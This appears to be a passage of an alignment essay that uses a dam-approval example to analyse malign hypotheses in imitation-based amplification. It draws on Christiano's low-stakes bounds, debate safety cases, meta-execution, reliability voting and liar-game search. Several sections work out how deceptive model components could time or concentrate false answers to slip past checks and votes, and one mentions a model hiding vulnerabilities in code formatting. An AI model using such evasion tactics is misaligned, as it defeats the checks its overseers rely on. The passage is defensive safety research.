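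## What would make a single step harmless?

If the engineer checks 1% of the answers at random, malign hypotheses can capture about 6,900 answers in expectation. A city could tolerate 6,900 wrong answers about the color of survey pegs, but not one wrong verdict on a dam. So whether a given number of captured answers is acceptable depends on how much harm each one can do.

### Christiano's definition of low stakes

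Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behavior over long periods then matters, where "long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In 2021, Christiano gave a formal version. A system produces T outputs, one after another. U_t(y) is the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and all its later outputs are aligned, which for an imitator means that they are what the human would have said. The definition then needs two more quantities:

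- ρ is the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′) for two outputs at the same step. It measures how much one output can matter if everything after it goes well.
- k is the delay before retraining. When the system makes decision t + k, it has already trained on all the data up to step t.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve. Suppose ρ is 0.01 units, k is 10 and T, the number of decisions, is a million. Ignoring the constant factor, the permitted loss is 100 units, or 1% of the 10,000 units that the system could lose by choosing the worst output every time. Over 100 million decisions, the permitted loss is 0.1% of the maximum. Meeting this goal offers little protection if ρk, the damage the system can do before anyone retrains it, is a large part of everything at stake.

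The total loss is a sum of separate losses, one for each step. To see why, suppose we start with a run in which every output is aligned. We replace the outputs one at a time, in order, with those the system actually gave, keeping the later outputs aligned. Each replacement adds at most ρ to the loss, and adds nothing if it changes nothing. After T replacements, we have the run that actually happened.

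This is why average performance is good enough. The system can train on the decisions that actually come up, so nobody has to foresee the trickiest ones and prepare it for them. When the questions change, the system may do badly for a while, but it learns from the new data, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. Stochastic gradient descent provably achieves a √T bound only when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), and a neural network's isn't. Christiano expected a similar bound to hold in practice if training can find the aligned system about as easily as an unaligned one.

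The system also needs a good training objective, because retraining corrects a bad answer only if the objective scores it as bad. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) examine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and is trained through debates, in which two AI systems argue and a simulated human judge picks the winner. If this training still leaves a share r of the answers wrong, their bound on the total loss becomes O(ρk√T + ρrT). The extra term, ρrT, grows in proportion to the number of answers. In the example above, with r = 1%, both terms are 100 units after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first is 1,000 units and the second is 10,000.

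A Bayesian imitator's objective is simply to match the engineer, so no amount of retraining will correct the engineer's own mistakes.

### A test for a divided task

The same step-by-step replacement gives a test for the dam. If malign hypotheses capture N answers, the city loses at most Nρ compared with a tree of faithful imitations. The arrangement passes if Nρ is less than the smallest loss that would count as a catastrophe.

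Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 units, about what the city would lose if the dam failed. With 6,900 captured answers across everything the city ever uses the imitator for, ρ has to stay below about 0.14 units. A single tree has only 1,000 answers to capture, so for one dam a ρ just under 1 unit would be enough.

A ρ of 0.14 leaves no margin, because 6,900 is an average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the loss reaches 1,000 units is at most the expected loss divided by 1,000. To bring this bound down to 1%, the city would need a ρ of about 0.0014.

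The limit is also stricter if the engineer's answers vary, because malign hypotheses can then shift many probabilities slightly. With a prior ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ and checks on 1% of the answers, these hypotheses could change about 59,000 answers out of a million, so ρ would have to stay below 0.017. Over 100 million answers, ρ would have to stay below 0.0017.

Different calls can have different limits. The expected total harm is at most the deviation budget times the largest value of h/x, where h is the harm a captured answer to a call can do and x is the chance that the engineer checks it. With a budget of 69.3, h/x can't exceed 14.4 units. If the engineer spends ten checks on each tree, as in the earlier example, the limits are:

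| Call | Chance of a check | Most harm one captured answer may do |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | 100% | 14 units |
| One topic | 11% | 1.6 units |
| One narrow question | 0.6% | 0.09 units |

Buhl and colleagues use a closely related test, which compares the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, Z, with the number the system can be expected to take. If a system takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% are bad, that makes about ten bad actions, so Z has to be well above ten. They assume that every error is the worst one possible, because nobody can predict which errors training will miss.

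The value of ρ must hold in every situation the tree can reach, including those that earlier captured answers have set up, because an answer that is harmless on its own may be very dangerous after three other captured answers.

### Making one answer matter less

A malign hypothesis can do less with a short answer. If a narrow check returns only yes or no, it can send only one of two messages. A two-page report could include an argument designed to mislead the copy that reads it. Long answers also involve many choices that don't affect their quality. *Unexploitable search*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that hides vulnerabilities across hundreds of lines of code by varying spaces, comments and variable names.

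But a one-word answer can still determine the reader's conclusion if the reader relies on it completely. The way the copy above combines the answers also matters. If it averages 36 scores between 0 and 100, one captured score can move the result by at most 2.8 points. If it adds up numbers of any size, one captured number can ruin the total. An average would be a poor way to judge a dam, though, because one leak can matter more than 35 good results.

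Another way to reduce the harm is to let the copies give information but not act on it. Buhl and colleagues divide their research system this way. One copy advises the developers and can't run any code, so it can influence the world only by persuading them to do things. Another copy runs experiments in an offline datacenter for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacenter, which limits how far bad actions can build on each other.

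In the dam example, every copy only writes text and cannot order concrete or open a gate. This helps only as long as somebody is free to disbelieve the text. An engineer who signs whatever the tree recommends is in effect letting it act. Buhl and colleagues list misleading advice, blackmail and overreliance among the risks of a copy that only advises.

Actions that people can undo are also less risky. Under ρ's assumption that all later outputs are aligned, if later answers can repair a mistake, the only losses are the effort of the repair and the damage done in the meantime. A captured answer that sends a drilling crew to the wrong place sets the city back a few days, but one that leads the city to fill the reservoir may leave no time to undo anything.

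*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) states that most reinforcement learning algorithms with guarantees about total loss assume that all errors are recoverable. It proves that an agent can do without this assumption if it avoids catastrophes by asking for help. This approach again relies on prevention, which may require far more questions than an engineer can answer.

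### Copies that never see the whole question

The last way to lower ρ is to show each copy very little. Christiano's most detailed proposal for this is meta-execution, from 2016. A copy of the human reads short messages that contain pointers to other messages, and can answer a question without opening everything the question points to.

At the top of the dam tree, a copy might read "Is [1] safe at [2]?", where [1] points to the design and [2] to the site records. It can then:

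- open one of the pointers and look at another small part of the material
- create a new copy and send it a message, such as "Which parts of [1] depend on [2]?"
- write a reply, which can contain pointers of its own, and stop.

The reply to that question might be "the parts in list [3]", and the copy can pass [3] on to others without reading the list. Many levels down, a copy compares one number from a borehole log with one limit and may never learn that the original question is about a dam. Messages never change once written, so no copy has to track what the others have done to a shared document.

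Christiano hoped that meta-execution would provide security amplification, combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. An attack here is an input that reliably makes a person behave badly, such as a clever but false argument. Adding more copies doesn't help if they all read the same argument, because they all fail in the same way. Breaking the argument into pieces might help if no piece is enough to mislead the copy that reads it.

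One of Christiano's examples is an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, no copy has to read the whole phrase. One copy reads a message like "the sentence with list of words [x]", and separate copies each look at a single word. Others build up the meaning as a claim that something lacks a property, with a pointer to that property. The attacker now has to get a copy to write the phrase itself. The copies can make that harder by varying their wording at random, even if they don't know what the phrase is.

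*Universality and security amplification*, also by Christiano, sets out the general argument. It measures a question's complexity by how many questions you would have to collect before that one appeared, if a careful person made them up at random, often by taking a subquestion of another random question. If every question above a certain complexity splits into simpler ones, and the simplest attack on a person is above that level, a group of people working together can reduce any attack to harmless pieces. A group of such groups should be even harder to attack.

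The argument depends on each subquestion leaving out enough of the original. Christiano calculates that when each question splits into 16 parts, a part is simpler than the whole if it leaves out about five bits of information. For example, the subquestion "Did this happen before 1929?" could belong to thousands of larger questions, so it reveals little about any of them.

Whether a step is harmless also depends on simple questions being safe. Christiano felt fairly confident that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but quite unsafe about 10³⁰. One person could write about 200,000 test questions a year, and people deliberately looking for attacks might find them ten to 1,000 times as often as random questions would. A modest team could therefore do the equivalent of testing 100 million random questions. *Understanding Iterated Distillation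 and Amplification* calls the kind of human this requires a "low bandwidth overseer", who can read only inputs from a finite set and passes everything else on unread.

If the set of possible inputs were small enough, people could answer every one in advance, which would solve the problem of captured answers much more simply. At 200,000 answers a year each, 500 people could answer 100 million questions in a year. A computer could then look up the answers, leaving no predictor for a malign hypothesis to influence. Christiano mentions a giant lookup table like this, though as a possible core for reasoning and not as a defense against malign hypotheses. With 10³⁰ possible inputs, nobody could fill in the table, and the city would need an imitator again.

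But people can't break down everything they know how to do. Someone who learned French from examples may need to read a whole sentence to translate it. If no copy is allowed to read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of splitting, the group may know no French at all. An engineer who can tell from a glance at a drill core that something is wrong may lose that ability in the same way. Christiano proposed splitting the tasks anyway and accepting the losses, as long as enough of these limited copies could together still solve arbitrarily hard problems. Nobody knows whether they could. In the 2018 exchange, Christiano gave a more than 50% chance that the human's part could be reduced to small questions or removed altogether, assuming that amplification works at all.

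Christiano later wrote in a note added to the security amplification proposal that the basic approach is still plausible, but that it is now clear meta-execution can't work on its own.

Even a working version would remove only the weaknesses that come from the human. Christiano's proposal relies on other methods to deal with any weaknesses that come from the learning process, including malign hypotheses. Small messages would still limit what a captured answer can do to the copy that reads it. They would also make it harder for a malign hypothesis to work out which answers are worth capturing, but only if the hypothesis sees no more than the copy does. If a predictor learns from a running record of all the questions, its hypotheses may be able to read that record, and a capable hypothesis could reassemble the dam example from its pieces.

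### The copy that writes the final answer

None of this helps with the call at the top. The imitated engineer who writes the verdict can read 27 reports of leaking rock and still write "safe". One captured answer there does 1,000 units of damage to the city, about 70 times the limit of 14 in the table above for a verdict that the engineer always checks. More checks after the event can't fix this, because every verdict is already checked.

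Christiano insisted that low stakes must be a feature of the real-world problem, so the assumption doesn't cover high stakes that a method creates internally. A tree creates such stakes if it divides its work into 999 harmless calls and then sends all the results through one copy.

Meta-execution doesn't remove this problem. The program reads the final message through small questions, such as what its first character is, and these can be as small as yes-or-no questions. But the copy that wrote the message has already decided what it contains, and when the message is a single "yes" or "no", one wrong reading is enough to reverse it.

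The city could replace the top copy with a fixed rule, such as approving the dam only if none of the 27 topic reports lists a fault. A captured report would then do harm only if no other report would have revealed the same fault. But if the leak shows up only in the seepage report, capturing that report can do as much harm as capturing the verdict could.

It would be safer for the real engineer to write the verdict. This would prevent a captured answer in that call, and it is practical because there is only one verdict per dam. The 27 topic reports could still be captured answers, and at 1.6 units each they fail the test if the engineer would approve a bad dam because of one false report.

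Buhl and colleagues add checks before anyone uses the final output. They train a version of the system to look for false claims in the finished paper, hold a debate about the paper several times, and use the paper only if it passes every time. In the dam example, if construction waits until the checks are finished, a false verdict that they catch would delay the dam by a month instead of causing a flood. The checks don't help with problems they can't detect, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper could be misleading without containing a false statement. They also consider their overall argument weak with current techniques.

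For some tasks, the final output is one small decision among many. Suppose an agency approves thousands of farm ponds, and each pond that fails floods an empty field, a loss of 1 unit. If the engineer checks every verdict afterwards, malign hypotheses can produce about 69 false verdicts, for a total loss of about 69 units. This is far below 1,000, so the task passes the test even though a single copy writes each verdict.

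The city could try to make the dam more like this by filling the reservoir one meter at a time. After each meter, it would measure the leakage and ask a new tree whether to continue. One captured "yes" then adds only the risk of one more meter, as long as the next answer is honest and the dam gives some warning before it fails. If the foundation gave way suddenly, the city would have no chance to stop. Filling the last few meters would also still be a large decision.

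### Many small pieces that nobody understands

Low stakes at every step don't make the whole process safe. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces, spread over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand what the systems were doing. The situation would get worse gradually, and nobody would recognize any particular change as the problem.

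The deviation budget doesn't protect against this, because approving a harmful step doesn't count as a captured answer if the engineer would also approve it, so there is no limit on how often it can happen. If ρ is only 0.001 units and 1% of answers are wrong in ways the engineer can't see, 100 million answers could add up to a loss of 1,000 units.

It could even happen without any malign hypotheses. Christiano points out that well-meaning copies can behave badly as a group. One copy might ask what the user wants and get a description of their values, and another might then ask which behavior is best according to that description. Both questions seem innocent, but if the description is slightly wrong, the group will be working hard toward the wrong goal. The tree might, for example, recommend a slightly longer gap between dam inspections each year, with good reasons every time. The engineer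 could check and agree with every recommendation, and the dam could still go uninspected for a decade.

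## Can a limited number of captured answers still add up to a catastrophe?

The city's test for a divided task multiplies the number of captured answers by ρ, the most harm that one answer can do. The result is reliable if ρ allows for the effects of other captured answers, but those effects are hard to measure. A designer is more likely to estimate ρ by changing one answer in a tree where all the others are correct and seeing how much worse the outcome gets.

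Adding up harms measured in this way requires a further premise. Suppose malign hypotheses capture a set S of answers and every other call is a faithful imitation. If h(S) is the resulting loss, the premise is that

h(S) ≤ the sum of h({i}) over every answer i in S.

The premise is that captured answers do no more harm together than the sum of the harms each would do alone. The deviation budget can't guarantee this, because it limits only the number of captured answers. Whether the premise holds depends on how the tree combines them.

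### Products, averages and joint approvals

Suppose the tree calculates the dam's safety margin by multiplying many factors, each from a different copy. The margin is the load the dam can carry divided by the load it will face. If a captured factor can be at most 1% too high, one captured factor raises the margin by at most 1%. But 69 of them, the expected number at a prior ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, can multiply it by up to 1.01⁶⁹, or 1.99. If the city requires a margin of 1.5, a dam with a true margin of 0.76 could pass, even though it can't carry the load it will face.

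Adding the separate effects would have predicted an increase of 69%, which is too low but of the right order of magnitude. The gap is much wider for larger errors. If each factor is 10% too high, adding the effects gives a margin 7.9 times the true one, while multiplying the factors gives about 720 times. With errors of 0.1%, the two methods nearly agree, giving increases of 6.9% and 7.1%. To keep the total error from 69 captured factors below 10%, the city would have to hold each factor to within about 0.14% of its true value.

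The formula could also multiply fewer factors. With only five, malign hypotheses can raise the margin by at most 5.1%, however much of their budget is left.

An average is much safer. If the tree averages 1,000 estimates of similar size and none can be wrong by more than 1%, 69 captured estimates can move the result by at most about 0.07%. The premise holds exactly here, because an error in one estimate moves the average by the same amount whatever the other estimates are. But something, such as a simple program that rejects any estimate outside a fixed range, must enforce the 1% limit.

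Approvals can violate the premise completely. Suppose the city fills the reservoir only if three copies approve, and each would notice the leaking rock. One or two false approvals do no harm, but three cause a flood.

| How the tree combines the answers | Captured answers | Sum of separate effects | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1,000 estimates, each within 1% | 69 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
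| Product of factors, each within 1% | 69 | 69% | 99% |
| Three approvals, all required | 3 | no harm | an unsafe dam |

The last case is awkward because requiring several approvals is a common way to make each one less dangerous. No single answer can then do harm alone, so a designer who tests the arrangement by changing one answer at a time would conclude that it is safe. Changing three at a time would reveal the problem, but a tree of 1,000 calls has about 166 million sets of three and more than 10¹⁰⁷ sets of 69, so nobody can try them all. The city needs a reason why no set can do much harm, and the arithmetic of an average provides one.

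### How an attack on many answers can give itself away

An attack that needs many captured answers also gives the engineer many chances to notice it. If the engineer checks each answer with probability x before the city acts, the chance of missing all k captured answers is (1 − x)ᵏ. This gives:

| Captured answers the attack needs | Chance of missing them all, 1% checked | Chance of missing them all, 10% checked |
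|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 3 | 97% | 73% |
| 69 | 50% | 0.07% |

It therefore helps to design the tree so that serious harm would require many captured answers, far more than the three approvals, and to wait for the checks before pouring concrete.

The table assumes that the engineer recognizes a captured answer when checking it. That is reasonable for a false report of tight rock. But if the engineer's own estimates of a factor vary by 1% from day to day, the engineer can't tell by checking that a factor 1% too high is a captured answer. This makes the attack on the product hard to detect as well as powerful.

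The timing of the imitator's updates also matters. If the engineer is deterministic and the imitator updates after every answer, an attack on three approvals needs three groups of malign hypotheses, and the first two lose all their weight before the attack succeeds. If the whole tree runs before an update, a single hypothesis can capture all three approvals.

### An objection from 2018

In the 2018 forum discussion of Christiano's research agenda, a commenter questioned his hope of training a model that never fails catastrophically, meaning in a way that nobody could recover from even if it happened in the lab. The commenter said this seemed incompatible with using AI for large tasks such as preventing nuclear war. Splitting a task into many small decisions and using something like a vote can protect it from a few random bad decisions. But the task is still vulnerable to many small decisions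 that are bad in a correlated way, which the commenter thought was the more likely result of flaws in the AI's models. Avoiding catastrophe would then be an inseparable part of all the AI's reasoning.

Christiano agreed that nobody can split off the risk of catastrophe, and admitted to having spoken carelessly. The discussion then turned to a less formal plan that combines good average performance with a guarantee against catastrophic behavior. The commenter wrote the plan's implied measure of success as

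V = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o)).

Here π is the system's policy, o is a situation and a is the action the policy chooses in it. The first term is the average score f over all situations, and the second is the worst catastrophe c that the policy would cause in any single situation. Real utility can depend on combinations of actions, which neither term captures. For example, the three false approvals hardly change the average over 1,000 answers, and none of them is catastrophic in its own situation. The commenter saw no good argument that people could easily find an f and c that make V a close enough substitute for what they want.

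Some of the commenter's examples are not a problem here. One wrong character can crash a program, but a second does little extra damage if the program is already broken. Together, the errors do less harm than the sum of what each would do alone, so the city's test is merely too strict. Another example is a group of copies that must all meet at the same place, so the value of each decision depends on the others.

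Christiano replied that the easy way to think about performance is by marginal impact, the difference one decision makes given all the others. This measure has a known weakness. If a prize requires three correct answers and a system currently gets none, one correct answer earns nothing, so the system has no incentive to improve. Christiano's schemes mostly leave such problems to the overseer, who can score a decision by what it will be worth after training. An overseer could likewise penalize the first false approval of a dam as though two more would follow.

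A Bayesian imitator has no such score to adjust, because it only predicts the engineer. The overseer's foresight would have to affect how often the engineer checks each call. An engineer who knows that three particular approvals are enough to fill the reservoir can check all three every time, but this works only for combinations that somebody has thought of.

Christiano also argued that every decision-maker has to deal with utility that isn't a simple sum, so the objection counts against amplification only if some rival unaligned AI would handle the difficulty better. This is a reasonable answer to the question of whether safe systems can compete, but it doesn't establish whether amplification would avoid a catastrophe.

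### More repetitions than the budget allows

One task in the same discussion tolerates errors much better. Christiano wanted an amplified system to test whether another model is safe by searching for an input on which that model would behave badly. The system can repeat the search any number of times, and one success is enough to reveal the problem. Christiano pointed out that a 10% failure rate means that 10% of the tests fail, not that there is a 10% chance of missing the problem altogether.

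Another commenter pointed out that if a system's errors so far are 1,000 below the proven limit, it could get the next 1,000 answers wrong and still stay within the limit, so repeating a test a few times proves nothing. Christiano agreed and said a guarantee would then require 1,001 runs, which would probably still be a tiny part of the total training time.

The same idea would deal with joint approvals. If a majority vote allows at most 100 captured answers, the city could require 101 approvals. As long as a faithful copy would refuse each approval for an unsafe dam, malign hypotheses can't capture enough answers to approve it.

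This is hard to apply to the dam because the city would need to know the prior ratio, and Christiano conceded that nobody knows the exact limit for a trained system either. The fault would also have to be visible in 101 places, but a thin seam of leaking rock might cross only one borehole. Asking about that borehole 101 times wouldn't help. If the imitator doesn't update between questions, one malign hypothesis can give the same false answer every time. Updating it requires the engineer to read the log, and the city can then use the engineer's answer.

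### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano proposed a more general remedy, reliability amplification, which combines several copies of an agent that usually behaves well into one that does so more reliably. Without it, ten steps that each have an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong give a bad answer about 10% of the time. A new imitator trained on such answers starts the next round with that 10% failure rate, so after a few rounds almost every answer could be bad.

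Let u be the chance that a copy is adversarial, meaning that it is trying to do harm throughout. For a single decision, the procedure is:

1. Draw three copies independently.
2. Let them discuss the question for a while, then have each propose an answer.
3. Have each copy vote for all the proposals it approves of.
4. Choose the proposal with the most approvals, picking at random if there is a tie.

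If u is 1%, the chance that at least two of the three copies are adversarial is 3u² − 2u³, or about 0.03%, and the procedure cannot correct those cases. The chance that exactly one is adversarial is about 2.9%. If the two good copies can't tell which proposal is bad, the group in effect picks at random and chooses the bad one a third of the time. The total error rate is then about 1%, no better than with a single copy. If the good copies always recognize the bad proposal, only the 0.03% remains, so the error rate falls from u to the order of u².

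The whole gain therefore comes from the good copies' ability to recognize a good answer. Christiano noted that they don't have to do this perfectly, because any real advantage over chance reduces the error rate and the group can repeat the procedure.

In the best case, voting reduces the error rate by much more than amplification raises it. With votes at each of the ten steps, an error rate of 1% per copy becomes about 0.3% for the whole answer, and the next round starts from that lower rate. But this works only if the initial error rate is below about 3.5%. If it is 5%, voting reduces each step's error to 0.7%, but the ten steps bring the total back up to 7%, and each further round makes it worse.

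Voting also reduces capability, because copies that spend time criticizing each other have less time for the question itself. Christiano expressed the overall condition as an inequality. Suppose a round of voting divides the error rate by R and costs Δ units of capability, while a round of amplification multiplies the error rate by R′ and gains Δ′ units. The two together can improve both reliability and capability if

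Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The left side of the condition is the capability gained for a given loss of reliability, and the right side is the capability lost in restoring that reliability. Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but far from certain.

### What a vote needs

*On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) traces the mathematics of correcting errors by vote to John von Neumann, who asked in 1952 whether a reliable computer could be built from unreliable parts. His method runs three copies of each calculation and passes the results to a gate that outputs the majority. The gate is also unreliable and sometimes outputs the opposite of the majority.

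Suppose each of the three inputs is wrong 20% of the time. A perfect majority gate would output the wrong answer 10.4% of the time. A gate that itself fails 10% of the time would be wrong 18.3% of the time, a small improvement on 20%. A gate that fails 20% of the time would be wrong 26.2% of the time, which is worse than using a single input. The threshold is a gate failure rate of one in six. Above it, the gate's output is less reliable than its inputs whatever their error rate, as long as they are right more often than not.

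Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that no tree-shaped circuit of three-input gates, in which each result goes to only one other gate, can compute reliably if its gates err one time in six or more. Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs. The threshold rises to about 23% for five inputs and approaches one half as the number of inputs grows.

The city could avoid part of this problem by letting an ordinary program count the votes. But the theorem also assumes that the gates fail independently, and von Neumann's method needs the three copies to err independently. Christiano agreed with a commenter that three identical agents are no more reliable than one.

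Reliability amplification has further requirements that a computer doesn't have. Three correct calculations of the same sum give the same number, but three good engineers may write three different good reports. Christiano gives the example of an agent that chooses at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies of the agent that give good answers can't recognize each other's answers as good, voting can't bring the error rate below 1%.

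Plans make agreement even harder. If three copies each have a different plan for investigating the foundations, choosing one copy's first step may commit the group to a plan that only that copy understands. If that copy later turns out to be adversarial, the others can't take over. To avoid this, the copies would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

The copies must also have similar abilities. Christiano thought that two friendly humans in a discussion with a malicious superintelligence would probably lose control of the outcome, even though they outnumber it. This requirement matters because a malign hypothesis might contain a whole civilization imitating an engineer. The city can limit the imbalance by allowing only short, fixed answers, which leave little room for persuasion.

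### Why voting fails at first

An imitator with a prior ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ fails every threshold from the start. If it draws three hypotheses at random, the chance that any of them is true is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰, and with a million draws it is still less than 10⁻²⁴. Nearly every vote comes from a malign hypothesis, so the majority answer is correct only while most of the malign hypotheses predict correctly.

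Voting helps against malign hypotheses that deviate separately. If 1% of the surviving weight deviates on a question, a single draw gives a captured answer 1% of the time, and a vote of three draws only 0.03% of the time. But if 90% deviates, the vote raises the chance of a captured answer from 90% to 97%. Malign hypotheses that account for the vote would therefore concentrate their deviations on fewer questions.

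A vote of three draws lowers the lifetime limit only modestly. Suppose the engineer is deterministic and checks every answer. When a share f of the surviving weight deviates, it uses −ln(1 − f) of the budget, and the vote gives a captured answer with probability 3f² − 2f³. The number of captured answers per unit of budget is highest when f is about 52%. Each attempt then uses 0.73 of the 69.3 budget and succeeds 53% of the time, which allows about 50 captured answers, compared with 69 for a single draw. Larger panels don't lower the limit further. As the panel grows, the limit approaches the 100 allowed by a majority vote over all the hypotheses.

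The checks therefore provide most of the protection. Once they have reduced the malign hypotheses to 1% of the weight, voting can replace them, because a vote among three draws will then give a captured answer at most 0.03% of the time. But nobody can tell when the weight has fallen that far, because a vote among malign hypotheses that are still predicting correctly looks just like a vote among faithful imitations.

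Taking the three votes from separately trained imitators might help if their errors were unrelated, but Hubinger's doubt about networks trained in the same way applies here too.

### Searching when some answers are lies

Votes treat every question separately. A better method might choose its questions so that a limited number of false answers can't change the final result. Mathematicians have studied this as the Rényi-Ulam game, which Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam invented independently. One player thinks of a number between one and a million, and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie up to an agreed number of times.

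Without lies, 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of a million candidates, because each question can halve the remaining candidates and a million is just under 2²⁰. If one answer may be a lie, 25 questions are enough, compared with 60 if each question is asked three times and the majority answer is taken. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof based on weights.

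With j questions left, a number that agrees with all the answers so far has a weight of j + 1, since the lie could come at any of the j remaining answers or not at all. A number that contradicts exactly one answer has a weight of 1, because the lie must already have happened. Any question divides the total weight between "yes" and "no", so the liar can always choose the answer that leaves at least half. With 24 questions, the starting weight is 25 million. Halving this 24 times leaves more than 1, so the liar can always keep at least two candidates alive. With 25 questions, the weight starts at 26 million, which is less than 2²⁵, and the questioner can win:

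1. The first 20 questions ask for the binary digits of the number. One candidate then agrees with every answer, and 20 others contradict exactly one. With five questions left, their total weight is 6 + 20 = 26, which is less than 2⁵.
2. The next question asks whether the number is in a group made up of the leading candidate and 11 of the others.
3. If the answer is no, at most 16 candidates remain and the liar has no lies left, so four ordinary halving questions find the number. If the answer is yes, the leading candidate and 11 others remain, and the next group contains the leading candidate and four of those.

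This resembles the halving argument for a Bayesian imitator, except that the weights here track possible lies instead of hypotheses about the human.

Protecting against further lies takes surprisingly few extra questions. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys results that include the exact number of questions needed for any number of lies. For nine or more lies, it is three times the number of lies plus 26.

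| Lies allowed | Questions needed to find one number in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 29 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 69 | 233 |
| 100 | 326 |

If a tree of imitated engineers could use this method to find one faulty joint among a million, 69 captured answers anywhere in the search wouldn't change the result. Repeating each of the 20 questions 139 times and taking the majority would give the same protection, but would take 2,780 questions.

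To apply the theory, the city would need a firm limit on the number of lies, but the figure of 69 is an average. The problem must also be a search through a known list, with a definite answer to every question about any group of items. "Which joint is faulty?" may fit this description if exactly one joint is faulty and the engineer can test any group of joints together, but "Is this design safe?" doesn't fit. The questioner must also make no mistakes, so a program would have to choose the questions, because a malign hypothesis could capture an imitated engineer's choice.

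A malign hypothesis could give the same false answer every time it sees a question, so asking again would reveal nothing. Pelc describes a version of the game for faults of this kind. Once the questioner has asked about a group of candidates, they may not ask about that group again, or about all the candidates outside it. With one lie and more than three candidates, this version takes no more questions than the ordinary game.

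A bigger obstacle is that the game simply assumes a limit on lies, whereas the imitator has one only because the engineer checks its answers. Suppose the engineer checks 1% of them. Malign hypotheses can then capture about 6,900 answers, and a search that tolerates this many takes about 20,700 questions. The engineer would check about 207 of those, but could have found the joint alone by answering 20. Checking a smaller share doesn't help, because the number of captured answers to guard against rises in proportion. Even ignoring that the limit is an average, the method saves the engineer work only if the deviation budget is below about 6.6, which means a prior ratio of less than about 700. A gap of 100 bits is a far larger ratio, so the engineer should do the search alone.

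The game still shows that a well-chosen set of questions can survive many coordinated lies with few extra questions per lie. This holds whatever strategy the liar uses, so unlike voting, the method doesn't depend on errors being independent. However, honest answers must outnumber lies by about two to one over the whole search, and nothing guarantees that ratio in any particular search when malign hypotheses dominate the imitator.

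### Treating every answer as hostile advice

Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher, proposed a different kind of amplification in 2025, developed with help from Abram Demski. Wyeth considered HCH and similar schemes highly unstable. In adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, a trusted human, the principal, uses a strict protocol to consult an advisor that is only slightly smarter. An imitator then learns to act as the pair did and becomes the principal for the next round, with a smarter advisor.

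The proposal requires the amplification protocol to guarantee that no advice the principal chooses to use will leave the principal worse off in expectation, even if the advisor selects it to do harm. This is a much stronger requirement than good average behavior. Because the guarantee covers the advice as a whole, it wouldn't depend on the total harm being the sum of the harms from separate answers.

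One of Wyeth's examples shows how this could work. You can take $6 or gamble on a number drawn at random from a list of ten. Each number is a scrambled version of another, and the gamble pays $10 if a certain digit of the original is 1. You can't unscramble the numbers, but the advisor can, and you can easily check the results. If the advisor unscrambles seven numbers and all seven pay, the gamble is worth at least $7 on average, so you should accept. If it unscrambles only five and all five pay, it may be hiding five losers, so the gamble may be worth as little as $5 and you should refuse.

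The second case changes if you know the other five numbers are too hard for the advisor to unscramble. The advisor can't have hidden what it doesn't know, so you can treat each of those digits as a coin flip, and the gamble is worth $7.50 on average. Wyeth therefore wants an advisor that is only slightly smarter than the principal and whose limits the principal can understand.

In the strictest version, the principal writes down mathematical statements, the advisor tries to prove or disprove them, and a program checks the proofs. The program rejects false proofs, so the advisor can influence the principal only by failing to prove or disprove a statement. Each request gives the advisor at most one bit of influence, and a designer can consider the worst that all those bits could do together.

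A city could borrow part of this for the dam. It could require every favorable answer to come with evidence that a simple program can verify, such as a stability calculation based on measured data, and treat missing evidence as a fault. Captured answers that lacked evidence could then delay a good dam, but no number of them could get a bad one approved. However, much of what an engineer knows about rock and soil isn't provable; for example, no program can confirm that the boreholes are in the right places.

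Wyeth's proposal still needs faithful imitation, because each round ends by training an imitator on the pair. Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe, and suggested that if imitation proves less safe than hoped, people should also use the protocol with the imitators. They would then have to treat every imitated engineer in the tree as a possible enemy.

Most of the mathematics, including the design of the protocol, doesn't exist yet. Wyeth estimated a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if people did everything right. Wyeth later came to doubt that the plan could work by itself, because a language model can do a huge amount of calculation during training and store the results, which makes it very hard to put a reasonable limit on what such an advisor can work out. Without that limit, the principal has to assume that the advisor may be hiding every unfavorable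 fact, and can safely use much less of its advice.

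## Do real tasks split into small, error-tolerant steps?

The dam example assumes that 27 topics and 972 narrow checks cover everything that matters about a dam. Someone would have to find such a division, and it would have to work even when some of the answers are false. Researchers have tested parts of this with people and language models. Most of the tests involve accidental errors, which are easier to handle than strategically timed false answers from a malign hypothesis.

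### People working in short turns

The research organization Ought (2018) built two web apps to study what it called factored cognition, in which a group does complicated mental work while each person sees only a small part of it. In Mosaic, people worked through trees of questions and subquestions, much as in HCH. Ought left that structure out of Relay to find out how people would divide a problem without it.

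In a related experiment, people worked on math problems in ten-minute turns. A commenter on *Solving math problems by relay* recalls that one problem about prime numbers clearly needed a fast test of whether a number is prime. Someone could program that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Not every problem has such an obvious piece to hand over. Another commenter describes single experiments of this kind as small data points.

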